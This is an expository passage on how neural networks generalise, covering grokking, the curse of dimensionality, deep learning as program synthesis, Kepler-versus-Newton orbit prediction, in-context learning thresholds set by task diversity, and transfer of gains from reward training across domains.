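Stored answers and the circular method fit the training pairs equally well, so the loss doesn't distinguish between them. In this experiment, weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, led the network to the circular method. Storing about 3,830 answers takes some 26,000 bits and large weights, while one set of circles works for every pair. Weight decay is a soft inductive bias, like the graded penalty on Wilson's polynomial, here toward the solution with the shorter description.

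To see when the change happened, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the output at many points during training and measured the loss on the training pairs. In the first 1,400 passes, the removal raised the loss only slightly, so the network was relying on stored answers. Over the next 8,000, it raised the loss more and more, which showed that the circular method was gradually taking over, although accuracy on unseen pairs was still low. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the low accuracy to the stored answers, which added noise that spoiled the general method's output. Accuracy jumped only once weight decay had removed most of the stored answers.

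Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without weight decay or some other restraint. In Power and colleagues' run on division, the network generalised without weight decay, but it was trained on small random batches of examples, and they suggest that the noise from such batches steers training towards solutions that generalise. More data also shortens the delay. In one of their tasks, when the training set was between 25% and 30% of the table, each percentage point removed from it added 40% to 50% to the time needed to generalise.

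Delayed generalisation, or grokking, is poor evidence that a network has learned a general procedure. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes. Because a model can switch late from a fit that generalises poorly to one that generalises well without containing an algorithm, evidence for a procedure has to come from the weights.

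The circular method's generality also has limits. Training left out some pairs, but it almost certainly included every number many times. A new symbol for a 114th number would have no position on the circles.

But the same procedure can suit a task that looks different. The powers of 3 modulo 7, starting from $3^0$, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. We can multiply 2 by 6 by adding their exponents, 2 and 3, and looking up $3^5$, which is 5. This is correct because 12 is 5 modulo 7. Multiplication modulo 7, leaving out zero, is therefore addition modulo 6 with the numbers renamed. The two tasks are equivalent for a network whose inputs are arbitrary symbols, and Power and colleagues found that modular subtraction and division needed about the same amount of data. They trained a separate network for each operation, so the experiment shows that two domains can share a procedure but doesn't test whether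 a network would transfer it from one to the other.

The networks failed to generalise on some operations. For $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, they memorised up to 95% of the table but could not fill in the rest.

### What it would cost to fit any smooth function

Addition modulo 113 is small enough to store as a table. For tasks with many inputs, even a very large network could not store every answer, and interpolating between stored answers helps less than one might expect.

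Suppose a target function has $d$ inputs, each between 0 and 1, and is smooth in the sense that its first $s$ derivatives are bounded. One way to approximate it is to cut each axis into intervals of length $h$ and fit a simple polynomial in every cell. The error is then roughly $h^s$, so reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ requires $h=\varepsilon^{1/s}$. The number of cells, and so of parameters, is about

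$$\left(\frac1h\right)^d=\left(\frac1\varepsilon\right)^{d/s}.$$

With an error of 0.1, 20 inputs and smoothness 2, each axis needs about 3.2 intervals, which gives $3.2^{20}$, or about $10^{10}$, cells in total. For a photograph with a million pixels, the same error and smoothness would require $10^{500{,}000}$. This exponential growth with the number of inputs is called the curse of dimensionality. DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved in 1989 that any method that can approximate every such function needs a number of parameters that grows at this rate, provided the parameters change continuously with the target function.

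The universal approximation theorem guarantees that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough units. This does not explain why networks succeed, because polynomials have the same property and the theorem gives no useful limit on how many units are needed. As *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* argues, the success of networks must depend partly on special properties of the functions people want them to learn.

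One possibility is that these functions are compositional, meaning that they combine small functions of a few inputs each. A function of 20 inputs might combine them two at a time, like a knockout tournament, using 19 functions of two inputs. At smoothness 2, each small function needs about $10^{2/2}=10$ parameters. Ignoring constants, the costs compare as follows:

| Target with 20 inputs, smoothness 2, error 0.1 | Parameters |
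|---|---|
| Any smooth function | 10,000,000,000 |
| Depends on only 10 combinations of the inputs | 100,000 |
| Combines 19 functions of two inputs each | 190 |

Errors in early steps carry over into later ones, so the small functions have to be more accurate than the final answer. If each must be accurate to within 0.01, the last figure becomes 1,900, which is still tiny.

To exploit this structure, a network needs layers that can work on the results of earlier layers. A clear example is a tent-shaped function, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 at $x=1$. Two hidden units can compute it. Applying the function to its own output gives two tents side by side, and each further application doubles the number of tents. After 20 applications, the graph is a zigzag with about a million straight pieces. A deep network can compute this zigzag with 40 units, but a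 network with a single hidden layer needs roughly one unit for each piece, or about a million. Such results are called depth separations, and theorists have proved them for several other families of functions.

Poggio (2026), in *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning*, argues that efficient computation implies this structure, because any function that a computer can evaluate quickly must break down into small steps with few inputs each. If so, most useful tasks would have it. But even if a network can represent such a function, gradient descent may not find it. *Approximation is expensive* reports that networks fail to learn some of the functions in depth-separation proofs, and that typical networks have far fewer linear pieces than they could. The table also shows that, even without composition, a target needs far fewer parameters if it depends on a few combinations of its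 inputs or is very smooth. At smoothness 20, the formula gives only 10 parameters. The curse of dimensionality rules out the idea that networks succeed by fitting arbitrary smooth functions, but it doesn't establish that they find procedures.

### Deep learning as program synthesis

In *Deep learning as program synthesis* (January 2026), Zach Furman makes the more ambitious claim that deep learning works because it performs a tractable search for simple programs that explain the data. A program here is any solution that combines simple pieces, each with only a few inputs, whether or not it looks like code.

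Solomonoff induction, which dates from the 1960s, is the ideal version of such a search. It considers every program that could have produced the data and favours short ones, using the same kind of weights as the compression bounds. It predicts well whenever the data have any computable pattern, but no computer can carry it out. Furman hypothesises that gradient descent finds similar solutions in a completely different way.

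A commenter who had worked in program synthesis, the field that builds software to write programs, thought this added little to the familiar point that programs are functions, so finding one is a kind of curve fitting. Furman replies that the hypothesis is the surprising converse, that fitting a very flexible function by gradient descent tends to produce a simple program even though the objective doesn't require one. Fitting a polynomial doesn't do this, because choosing a polynomial fixes the form of the answer in advance.

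The distinction also depends on separating a program from the function it computes. A complete table of sums modulo 113 and the circular method give the same output for all 12,769 pairs. Another commenter objects that only the function matters for generalisation, so it would be enough to say that networks prefer simple functions. Furman answers that gradient descent changes the network's parameters, not the function directly. Two networks with identical outputs can have different gradients and so learn different things next. Furman's answer seems right, and it matters for transfer because another task could use parts of a network that has learned the circular method, but not parts of one that has learned the table.

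Furman's evidence from a realistic network comes from InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into a thousand categories. In 2020 Olah and colleagues traced how its later units draw on earlier ones. The unit for cars receives input from units for wheels, windows and car bodies, and responds when these appear in the right arrangement. Those units draw on units for curves and edges. The edge detectors that help to find wheels also help to find faces and buildings, so what the network learns from one category is available to others. A language model might have a comparable part that checks whether each condition of a rule holds, which is necessary both in a proof and in a dispute over a deposit. The image circuits make such a part plausible, but they aren't evidence that language models have one.

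Findings this clear are rare, and most come from small networks. Even on modular addition, the mechanism varies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier work found that networks without attention (the transformer's way of moving information between tokens) use every available frequency, which would be 56 for addition modulo 113, while one-layer transformers use far fewer. Changing the training settings also changed the circuits.

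Furman replies that a program can be present even if we can't read it. Neuroscientists who probed the transistors of a games console would see a mess, because the same transistor helps to keep the score and draw the figures, but the chip undoubtedly runs programs.

Modular multiplication may be a real case of this. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found the few strong frequencies of the circular method in networks trained on addition. In networks trained on multiplication, it usually found a tendency towards either cosines or sines alone instead. We would expect this if the networks used the same circles with the numbers renamed, as in the example with powers of 3. Renaming scrambles the order of the numbers, which spreads the method's few frequencies over many, so a researcher who looked only for strong frequencies could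 miss the procedure.

The reply is fair, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test by looking inside networks, because both orderly and messy networks would be consistent with it. Furman also concedes that the central term lacks a definition. Parameters can change smoothly from those of one program to those of another, with no obvious point where the first program stops and the second begins. For now, it is better to test behaviour, by checking whether networks learn tasks that have short programs and whether a network that predicts well can use what it has learned for something else.

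### Short programs that gradient descent struggles to find

Sparse parity is a version of the parity problem that was so hard for kernel regression. Only $k$ of the string's $n$ bits count, and the learner has to find out which. If five of 100 bits count, there are about 75 million possible sets, so identifying the right one takes about 26 bits of information. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so a learner that could check every set would almost always identify the rule from 40 examples.

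Gradient descent does much worse, because it needs partial progress to reduce the error. A network that has found four of the five relevant bits still does no better than chance, since the fifth bit flips the answer half the time. A commenter on Furman's essay cites work showing that the gradient contains a weak signal about the right set, but this signal shrinks exponentially with $k$. The computation needed grows roughly as $n^k$, which is $10^{10}$ in this example. This is close to the known limit for any method that learns from averages over noisy examples, so the difficulty isn't specific to neural networks. But when the labels contain no errors, ordinary algebra modulo 2 finds the rule from little more than 100 examples in a fraction of a second.

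The same commenter recalls an experiment with a similar puzzle made from pictures, in which the network had to combine the answers to several easy image questions by parity. The network stopped learning at about four questions when it was given only the final answer, but could manage about 20 when it was also given the answer to each question. The same short procedure solved the puzzle in both cases, but beyond about four questions the network learned it only when training also rewarded the individual answers.

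Furman accepts that such cases separate gradient descent from Solomonoff induction, and adds a more extreme one. Cryptographers use short programs whose output looks random to any feasible test. No method can learn these functions from examples in reasonable time, or the cryptography would fail. Furman suggests that gradient descent builds programs incrementally, reaching complex ones through simpler ones. If so, it should succeed only where a partial program already lowers the loss. This claim is narrower than a preference for short programs and fits the evidence better, but nobody can yet say in advance which real tasks meet the condition.

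### Orbits without the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of distance, and the same law also explains tides and falling objects. Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's law.

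They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems (about 20 billion tokens). Its predictions on new solar systems were nearly perfect, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation the predictions account for) above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to give the force on each planet. If the network had already been computing forces, a few examples should have been enough.

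The network predicted the forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues also searched for a formula that matched its output on each of five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, where $m_1$ is a mass. The same search recovered the correct law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

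The test was somewhat harder than it looks. The force depends on the planet's mass, which has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier sun, so a network given only positions has little information from which to infer the mass. But this can't explain the whole failure, because three of the five formulas left out distance as well.

Networks trained on records of the board game Othello almost always proposed legal moves. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong while still giving a board with exactly the right set of legal moves. The network had been trained to predict moves, which doesn't require telling apart two boards that allow the same moves. Networks whose behaviour followed the actual board more closely learned new tasks better, such as judging which colour had more pieces.

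The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to calling the orbit model a foundation model, a term for large models trained on broad data that serve many purposes. The objection is reasonable because a network trained only on orbits has never had to use a force for anything, whereas a language model trained on physics textbooks has.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) offers a more technical reply. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each as a separate token, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were as unrelated as two random words. Even after training, the best linear prediction of position from the network's representation had an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. A network that represents positions so roughly can hardly compute distances, let alone a force that depends on their square.

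Liu and colleagues gave their transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. Small errors then built up as the network predicted from its own predictions, so the researchers added noise to the training inputs to make it more robust to such errors. With these changes, a network that could see a long stretch of the orbit fitted an ellipse to it and continued the curve, as Kepler would have done. When they restricted the network to the most recent positions, its internal representations contained the gravitational force.

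The mathematics of motion suggests why. Over a short interval $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$r_{t+1}\approx 2r_t-r_{t-1}+a_t\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $a_t$ is the acceleration. The first two terms continue in a straight line, and the last is the pull of the sun. A network that sees only two positions has to get the acceleration from somewhere, and the force law is the simplest source. With a hundred positions, it can fit the ellipse and needs no force.

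The reply shows that a transformer can learn Newton's method, which the earlier result had put in doubt. It does not refute the main point of Vafa and colleagues, because accurate prediction still did not determine which method the network learned. The researchers shortened the context because they already knew that Newton's laws depend only on the present state. They also used simpler simulations, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass.

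Kepler's and Newton's methods are both procedures that work for orbits the network has never seen. Kepler's fails if there is a second sun, because the path is no longer an ellipse, while Newton's only needs the second sun's force added to the first. A network may also have no single procedure. Vafa and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that looked inside language models trained on Othello and on arithmetic and found large collections of narrow rules. Enough such rules can cover a familiar domain about as well as one general method, so a high score in that domain is weak evidence that the network could handle a task like predicting forces.

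## Learning new tasks from examples in the prompt

The networks in the previous section each learned a procedure for one task, such as adding numbers or predicting orbits. A language model can also learn new tasks from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. Given three deposit disputes with their rulings and then a fourth dispute, it can often work out the rule behind the rulings and apply it, although none of its parameters change. This seems hard to reconcile with the regression view at first, because the learning happens after the fitting has finished.

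### How a fitted function can itself learn

The difficulty disappears if we treat the whole prompt as the input. Suppose every training sequence comes from its own randomly drawn linear function, with weights $w$. The sequence lists pairs $x_i, y_i$, where $y_i = w\cdot x_i$ plus noise, and the network has to predict each $y_k$ from $x_k$ and the pairs before it. Training lowers the average of

$$\big(f_\theta(x_1,y_1,\dots,x_{k-1},y_{k-1},x_k)-y_k\big)^2.$$

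The weights $w$ change from one sequence to the next, so no single $w$ stored in the parameters would do. To predict well, the network has to estimate $w$ from the earlier pairs. For squared error, the best possible prediction is the average outcome given the prompt,

$$f^*=\mathbb E\big[w\mid x_1,y_1,\dots,x_{k-1},y_{k-1}\big]\cdot x_k,$$

which averages over all the possible tasks and gives more weight to those that fit the pairs better. Training is still regression, from sequences to numbers, but the function it fits is itself a method of doing regression.

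In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sequences from random linear functions, then tested them on new functions. Using the examples in the prompt, the transformers predicted outputs about as accurately as least squares, the best method for this problem. They stayed accurate under some distribution shifts, including when the final $x$ came from a different source than the examples. Other transformers learned to fit decision trees and small neural networks in the same way.

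Memorisation can't explain these results. Each linear function had 20 weights, and the model saw about 32 million functions in training. Using even the closest of these to approximate a new function would typically have given a squared error of about 0.2 (always answering zero gives 1), and the model's error was far lower than that.

### Gradient descent inside the network

One proposal is that a transformer does this by running gradient descent on the examples as it reads them. Start from $w=0$ and take one step of size $\eta$ on the squared error over $N$ examples. The new weights are $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$, so the prediction for a new input $x$ is

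$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

With the pairs (1, 0.5) and (2, 1) and $\eta/N=0.2$, the slope after one step is $0.2\times(0.5+2)=0.5$, which fits both pairs exactly.

The formula also describes attention. An attention layer compares the current token with each of the others and adds up information from them, weighted by the comparison. If a linear attention layer compares the $x$ parts and passes on the $y$ parts, its output is exactly $\hat y$. Linear attention leaves out the usual step of turning the comparisons into proportions.

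In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) wrote down parameters that make a layer perform one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt, then trained a layer from random parameters to see what it would learn. The trained layer's predictions matched those of one gradient step almost perfectly. After a correction for scale, averaging the trained parameters with the hand-written ones did not change the loss. The two layers also failed in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. These results are good evidence that the trained layer had learned gradient descent, at least in a network this small.

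The case is less clear for deeper networks. Von Oswald and colleagues found that several layers usually did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, and that a variant of gradient descent with a correction for curvature matched them well. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers instead use a second-order method, which takes curvature into account throughout and so needs far fewer steps. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) favours gradient descent with rescaled steps. It also points out that a transformer's ability to run an algorithm doesn't show that training will find the parameters for it. These accounts differ on how the network reaches its estimate, but in all of them it fits a new function to the prompt.

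The account also covers nonlinear functions. If ordinary network layers first turn each $x$ into features $m(x)$, attention can fit a linear model to the features, which amounts to kernel regression with the kernel $m(x)\cdot m(x')$. On this account, the network learns the kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are, during training and then applies it to the examples in the prompt.

A common objection is that such a layer does not contain gradient descent in any general sense. Suppose the prompt contains three examples with $x=1$ and outputs 1, 1 and 10. Their mean, 4, minimises squared error, while their median, 1, minimises absolute error. The layer's output is a weighted sum of the $y_i$, so no prompt can make it compute a median. Squared error is built into the formula, and no part of the layer represents a loss that could be replaced with another. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends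 the gradient-descent account to classification, which suggests that the idea is not limited to squared error, but a network that has learned the formula for one loss still can't switch to another.

The objection counts against von Oswald and colleagues' description of their networks as "mesa-optimizers", meaning trained models that run their own optimisation process. Such a layer resembles the fitted line in Zack Davis's essay. The objection matters less for generalisation, because the layer does use new data to estimate a slope it was not trained on.

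### Two slopes or every slope

The best prediction depends on which tasks the average covers. Suppose training used only two tasks, the slopes +1 and −1, with noise of variance 1. The prompt shows the pairs (1, 0.5) and (2, 1), which come from a slope of 0.5.

A model that has memorised the two tasks asks which of them produced the pairs. The squared errors sum to 1.25 for the slope +1 and to 11.25 for −1. With Gaussian noise, each task's weight is proportional to $e^{-\text{sum}/2}$, which gives 0.535 and 0.0036. After dividing by the total, the weights are 0.993 and 0.007, so the estimated slope is

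$$0.993\times 1+0.007\times(-1)\approx 0.99.$$

Ridge regression instead allows for every slope. It assumes that slopes follow a Gaussian distribution around zero, here with variance 1, and its estimate is

$$\frac{\sum_i x_iy_i}{\sum_i x_i^2+1}=\frac{0.5+2}{5+1}\approx 0.42.$$

This is a little low, because the assumption pulls the estimate towards zero, but more data reduce the pull:

| Pairs in the prompt | Slope that fits them exactly | Memorising estimate | Ridge estimate |
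|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0.5), (2, 1) | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| The same two pairs, ten times each | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| (1, 1), (2, 2) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The memorising estimate is close to the truth after one pair only because it passes 0.5 on its way from 0 to 1. Further pairs move it closer to 1, which is the wrong answer. In the last row, where the true slope is one of the two from training, the memorising model does better. Since every training prompt is of that kind, memorising has the lower training loss. A network that minimised its loss perfectly would therefore memorise any finite number of training tasks.

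### The task-diversity threshold

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues tested whether real transformers do this. They varied the number of distinct linear functions in training, up to about a million. Each function had eight weights, and each prompt had up to 16 pairs. They compared each transformer's predictions with the memorising estimate and with ridge regression.

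With up to about 64 tasks, the transformers matched the memorising estimate and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression, reaching it with far fewer tasks than the memorising estimate needed. The effect of training on more sequences from the same tasks reversed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below this threshold, the extra training made a transformer more like the memorising estimate and worse on new tasks, while above the threshold, it made the transformer more like ridge regression.

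Above the threshold, the transformers did well on new tasks because they did not fully minimise their training loss. A function with a lower loss existed, but training did not find it, even when the researchers ran a smaller model for four times as long. Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the transformer was just remembering the training tasks imprecisely because it had too many to store. They compared it with a predictor that blurred each training task into a range of nearby ones, with the amount of blur chosen to work best on new tasks. The transformer did better than this predictor, so imprecise memory alone does not explain its performance.

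The threshold also grew slowly as the problem got harder, roughly doubling each time the number of weights doubled, from about 16,000 tasks at 8 weights to about 65,000 at 32. The volume of the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights, so the transformers can't have succeeded by covering that space with examples.

Later work finds the same switch in other settings. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that the switch is very robust across tasks and training conditions. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the loss on new tasks rises during training if there are few training tasks and falls steadily if there are many. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a learner that can change its features with one that has a fixed kernel. More varied tasks improve both learners' performance on new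 tasks, but make the fixed-kernel learner less accurate on old ones.

### What sets the threshold

One possible explanation is that memorising takes longer when there are more tasks to memorise. Another is that the network lacks the capacity to memorise them all. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) presents evidence for both, at different numbers of tasks.

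Gibson and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences that each came from one of a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A chain with ten states is a ten-by-ten table of probabilities. The transformer can predict the next state in two ways. If the current state is 4, it can look back through the prompt for earlier 4s and count what followed them, which works for any chain. It can also identify which training chain produced the sequence and recall that chain's table, which needs a shorter prompt but fails on new chains. The researchers traced the flow of information through the network and found a separate circuit for each method.

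The counting circuit took about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, while memorising took longer with more chains. Below about 94 chains, the network memorised them first and the counting circuit never formed. This threshold roughly doubled when the researchers slowed the learning of the counting circuit, and rose about tenfold when they sped up memorising by giving the network each chain's identity. These interventions are strong evidence that timing sets the threshold, since slowing the circuit's learning left the architecture unchanged.

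With more than 94 chains, the network learned to count first but could still switch to memorising later. The switch took longer with more chains, and by extrapolation it would never happen with more than about 7,000. Gibson and colleagues attribute this second threshold to limited capacity. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that recalls the tables lowered the limit by a factor of ten.

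The threshold that Raventós and colleagues found looks more like the limit on capacity, because below it a transformer approached ridge regression and then moved away again. Making a small transformer deeper or wider raised the threshold, as this explanation predicts. But widening their larger transformer had no effect, which suggests that capacity isn't the only factor. Weight decay lowered the threshold, though it also reduced accuracy somewhat. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* proves that a single layer of linear attention needs only a small number of tasks to come close to the best ridge regression. Such a layer probably has too little capacity to memorise the tasks.

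Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, calculate the order of events from the data alone. Each of their documents is a string of tokens drawn at random from one of $D$ topics, and each topic is a list of probabilities for the $K$ possible tokens. For an unseen topic, the best prediction adds one to each token's count and divides by the new total. With $K=32$, a token that appears 7 times in the first 32 positions gets a probability of $(7+1)/(32+32)=1/8$ of coming next.

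A learner that estimates $p$ numbers from $n$ training tokens has an extra loss of roughly $p/2n$. The counting rule belongs to a family of functions with $K^2$ adjustable numbers, which is 1,024 here, however many topics there are. Storing 512 topics takes about 16,000 numbers. After 160,000 training tokens, the extra loss is about 0.003 for the counting rule and 0.05 for the stored topics. When there are many topics, the learner can therefore estimate the counting rule accurately sooner. But stored topics predict familiar documents better once the learner has estimated them accurately, so with enough data it switches to them. Small transformers followed both predictions closely, and their loss on new topics rose again after the switch.

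Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that models inevitably lose in-context learning as the data grow, unless something constrains the model or its training. A limit on capacity is one such constraint, which could reconcile their conclusion with the finding that extra training helps above a threshold. If so, the threshold depends on the model and the amount of training as well as on the tasks. A model with more capacity may need more varied tasks to keep it from memorising.

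### Tasks unlike those in training

In the experiments with a threshold, the new tasks came from the same distribution as the old ones. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) left some of the possible tasks out of training. Each task was a linear function with ten weights, and the weight vector had a fixed length, so tasks differed only in the vector's direction. The researchers trained transformers only on directions within a certain angle of a chosen one, then tested them on all directions, including nearly opposite ones.

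When the training directions extended to less than about 120°, the transformers did well only on directions like those in training. When the training directions extended further, the transformers did about equally well on all directions. The best possible predictor for the training tasks would have failed on directions that never occurred in training, because it gives them no weight. The transformers again generalised by departing from the function with the lowest training loss.

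The result is less dramatic than the angle suggests, because in ten dimensions most directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one, and about 94% of directions lie within 120° of it. But the threshold was also near 120° in three dimensions, where only 75% of directions lie within that angle. Noise in the data raised the threshold to about 135°.

The number of training tasks had a separate effect. With few tasks, the transformers memorised them. With many tasks from a narrow range of directions, they could learn new tasks within that range but not outside it. They could learn tasks in any direction only when trained on many tasks from a wide range of directions. The number of tasks is therefore an incomplete measure of diversity, as it was in the shared-subspace model.

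Functions of a different kind from those in training are much harder to learn from the prompt. Goddard and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which transformers largely failed when the relation between inputs and outputs changed after training, even if their training tasks had been diverse. Transformers also failed when the new weights were perpendicular to all those in training, and when the inputs came from a different distribution. Garg and colleagues found that a transformer trained on small neural networks could also learn linear functions from the prompt, but these were close to a special case of what it had already learned, because a small network can compute a linear function with two hidden units.

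### From regression problems to text

The experiments are consistent with the regression view of training, but they show that generalisation can depend on the number of different tasks in the training data, even when the number of examples is fixed. In the main experiment by Raventós and colleagues, every transformer saw 128 million sequences. A model trained on sequences from 64 tasks could only recognise those tasks, while one trained on sequences from 32,768 tasks could learn new tasks of the same kind. A network trained only on addition modulo 113 sees a single task, so no number of further sums would teach it to infer a different operation from examples.

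This is much harder to apply to language models, because nobody knows how to divide ordinary text into tasks and count them. Three deposit disputes might be one task, three tasks or part of a much larger task of applying rules to facts. Raventós and colleagues raise this problem themselves, but suggest that a moderate variety of tasks may be enough for language models to learn some quite unfamiliar ones. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised and general-purpose models, also cautions that the evidence on task diversity comes from settings much narrower than in-context learning as a whole.

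The circuit that counts what followed earlier occurrences of a state is a general form of the induction head, which researchers first identified in large language models. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes whatever came next more likely. The memorising circuit in the Markov-chain experiments compresses the prompt into a short list of numbers that identifies the task. When Gibson and colleagues copied this list from one sequence into a second, the network's predictions for the second sequence switched to the first sequence's chain. Researchers have proposed that language models use similar lists, called task vectors, but Gibson and colleagues say no one has yet found the circuit that would produce and use them.

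A task vector also doesn't show that a language model is only recalling old tasks. With enough capacity and enough different chains in training, the same kind of circuit in the stripped-down model could also predict chains that weren't in its training data. If a language model correctly decides the fourth deposit dispute, it may have inferred the rule from the three rulings or recognised a rule it had already learned from its training text. The answer alone doesn't show which it did, but testing the model on rulings that follow an invented rule could.

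## How far gains from reward training carry between domains

Several groups have tested whether reward training in one domain changes a language model's scores in others, and some report large gains while others report losses. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the models could already do before the training.

### Experiments with little or negative transfer

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 reward-trained models released by other groups with the models they had started from. It included only models whose makers had disclosed the data used for reward training. The 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive" reasoning, which meant medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the domains covered by a model's reward training and fell by 3.19 points in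 other domains.

Results varied widely between models. One coding model with 7 billion parameters gained 30 points on code and lost 23 on everything else, while a 14-billion-parameter version from the same family gained about 25 points on both. Eight of the 18 models lost accuracy even in the domains they had trained on. Without three of the models, the average change outside the training domains would be +1.3 instead of negative. But the medians, +1.7 inside the training domains and −2.5 outside them, have the same signs as the averages, so a small loss outside does seem typical.

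Released models differ in data, algorithm and size, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason at length by imitating a much larger one. They used GRPO to train three copies on 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on coding and one on knowledge. No copy improved significantly on the other two domains combined. Training on mathematics helped with code, and training on knowledge helped with mathematics, but training on mathematics or code lowered scores on the knowledge tasks. Among the released models, training on either mathematics or code had helped with the other.

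Hu and colleagues think the structure of the reasoning explains this. Mathematics and code both require exact steps in a fixed order, while legal and medical questions require judgement about loosely connected facts. The copy trained on knowledge problems also got worse at the knowledge benchmarks, which they attribute to the variety within that domain.

Some of the losses may have more to do with the format of the answers than their content. A model trained on finance fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions answered yes, no or maybe. Random guessing would score about 33%, so the marking program was presumably rejecting most answers for their format even before the finance training.

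Losses were more consistent among agents, models that act over many steps in an environment. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one text-based environment at a time and tested it in others. The environments were an online shop, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a house with chores to do and a science laboratory. Success rose by 20 to 61 points in the training environment but fell in 16 of 18 comparisons in the other environments.

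Similarity between environments was a poor predictor of how much training on one would hurt performance in another. The laboratory works much like the house, with similar objects and commands. Yet a model's success rate in the laboratory fell from 18% to 13% after training on Sokoban, and to 10% after training on household chores instead. Liu and colleagues found that training on environments with longer descriptions and harder planning hurt performance elsewhere less. Four environments are too few for a reliable correlation, but the researchers also tested the idea directly by adding irrelevant details to the descriptions during training, and this improved results in other environments. Perhaps this is because most environments require picking out what matters from a cluttered description.

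### Experiments with wide transfer

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, present more than a hundred programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of puzzle and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic tasks raised the model's algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. The few scores that fell dropped by at most 2.3 points.

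Training on games raised the algebra score by 21.8 points, although the model hardly improved at games. In a related run, its success rate on a game left out of training rose from zero to 3.3%. The algebra gain can't have come from skill at games, because the model had acquired so little.

Most comparisons of this kind change the training prompts and the type of reward together. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied them separately in *Where and What to Reward?*. Each run started from the model Qwen3-4B-Base and used 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition mathematics problems or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a program that checked the final answer or from a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score a whole response without seeing a reference answer.

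| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | AIME (harder mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | GPQA (science) | Arena-Hard (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 49.0 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 79.4 |
| Imitating mathematics solutions | 65.8 | 14.8 | 62.2 | 10.1 | 25.5 |

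Chat training improved MATH500 scores almost as much as mathematics training did. Better formatting explains little of this gain, because reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0% of answers, while correct solutions with a badly formatted answer fell only from 1.8% to 0.8%. Mathematics training still did better on the harder AIME problems.

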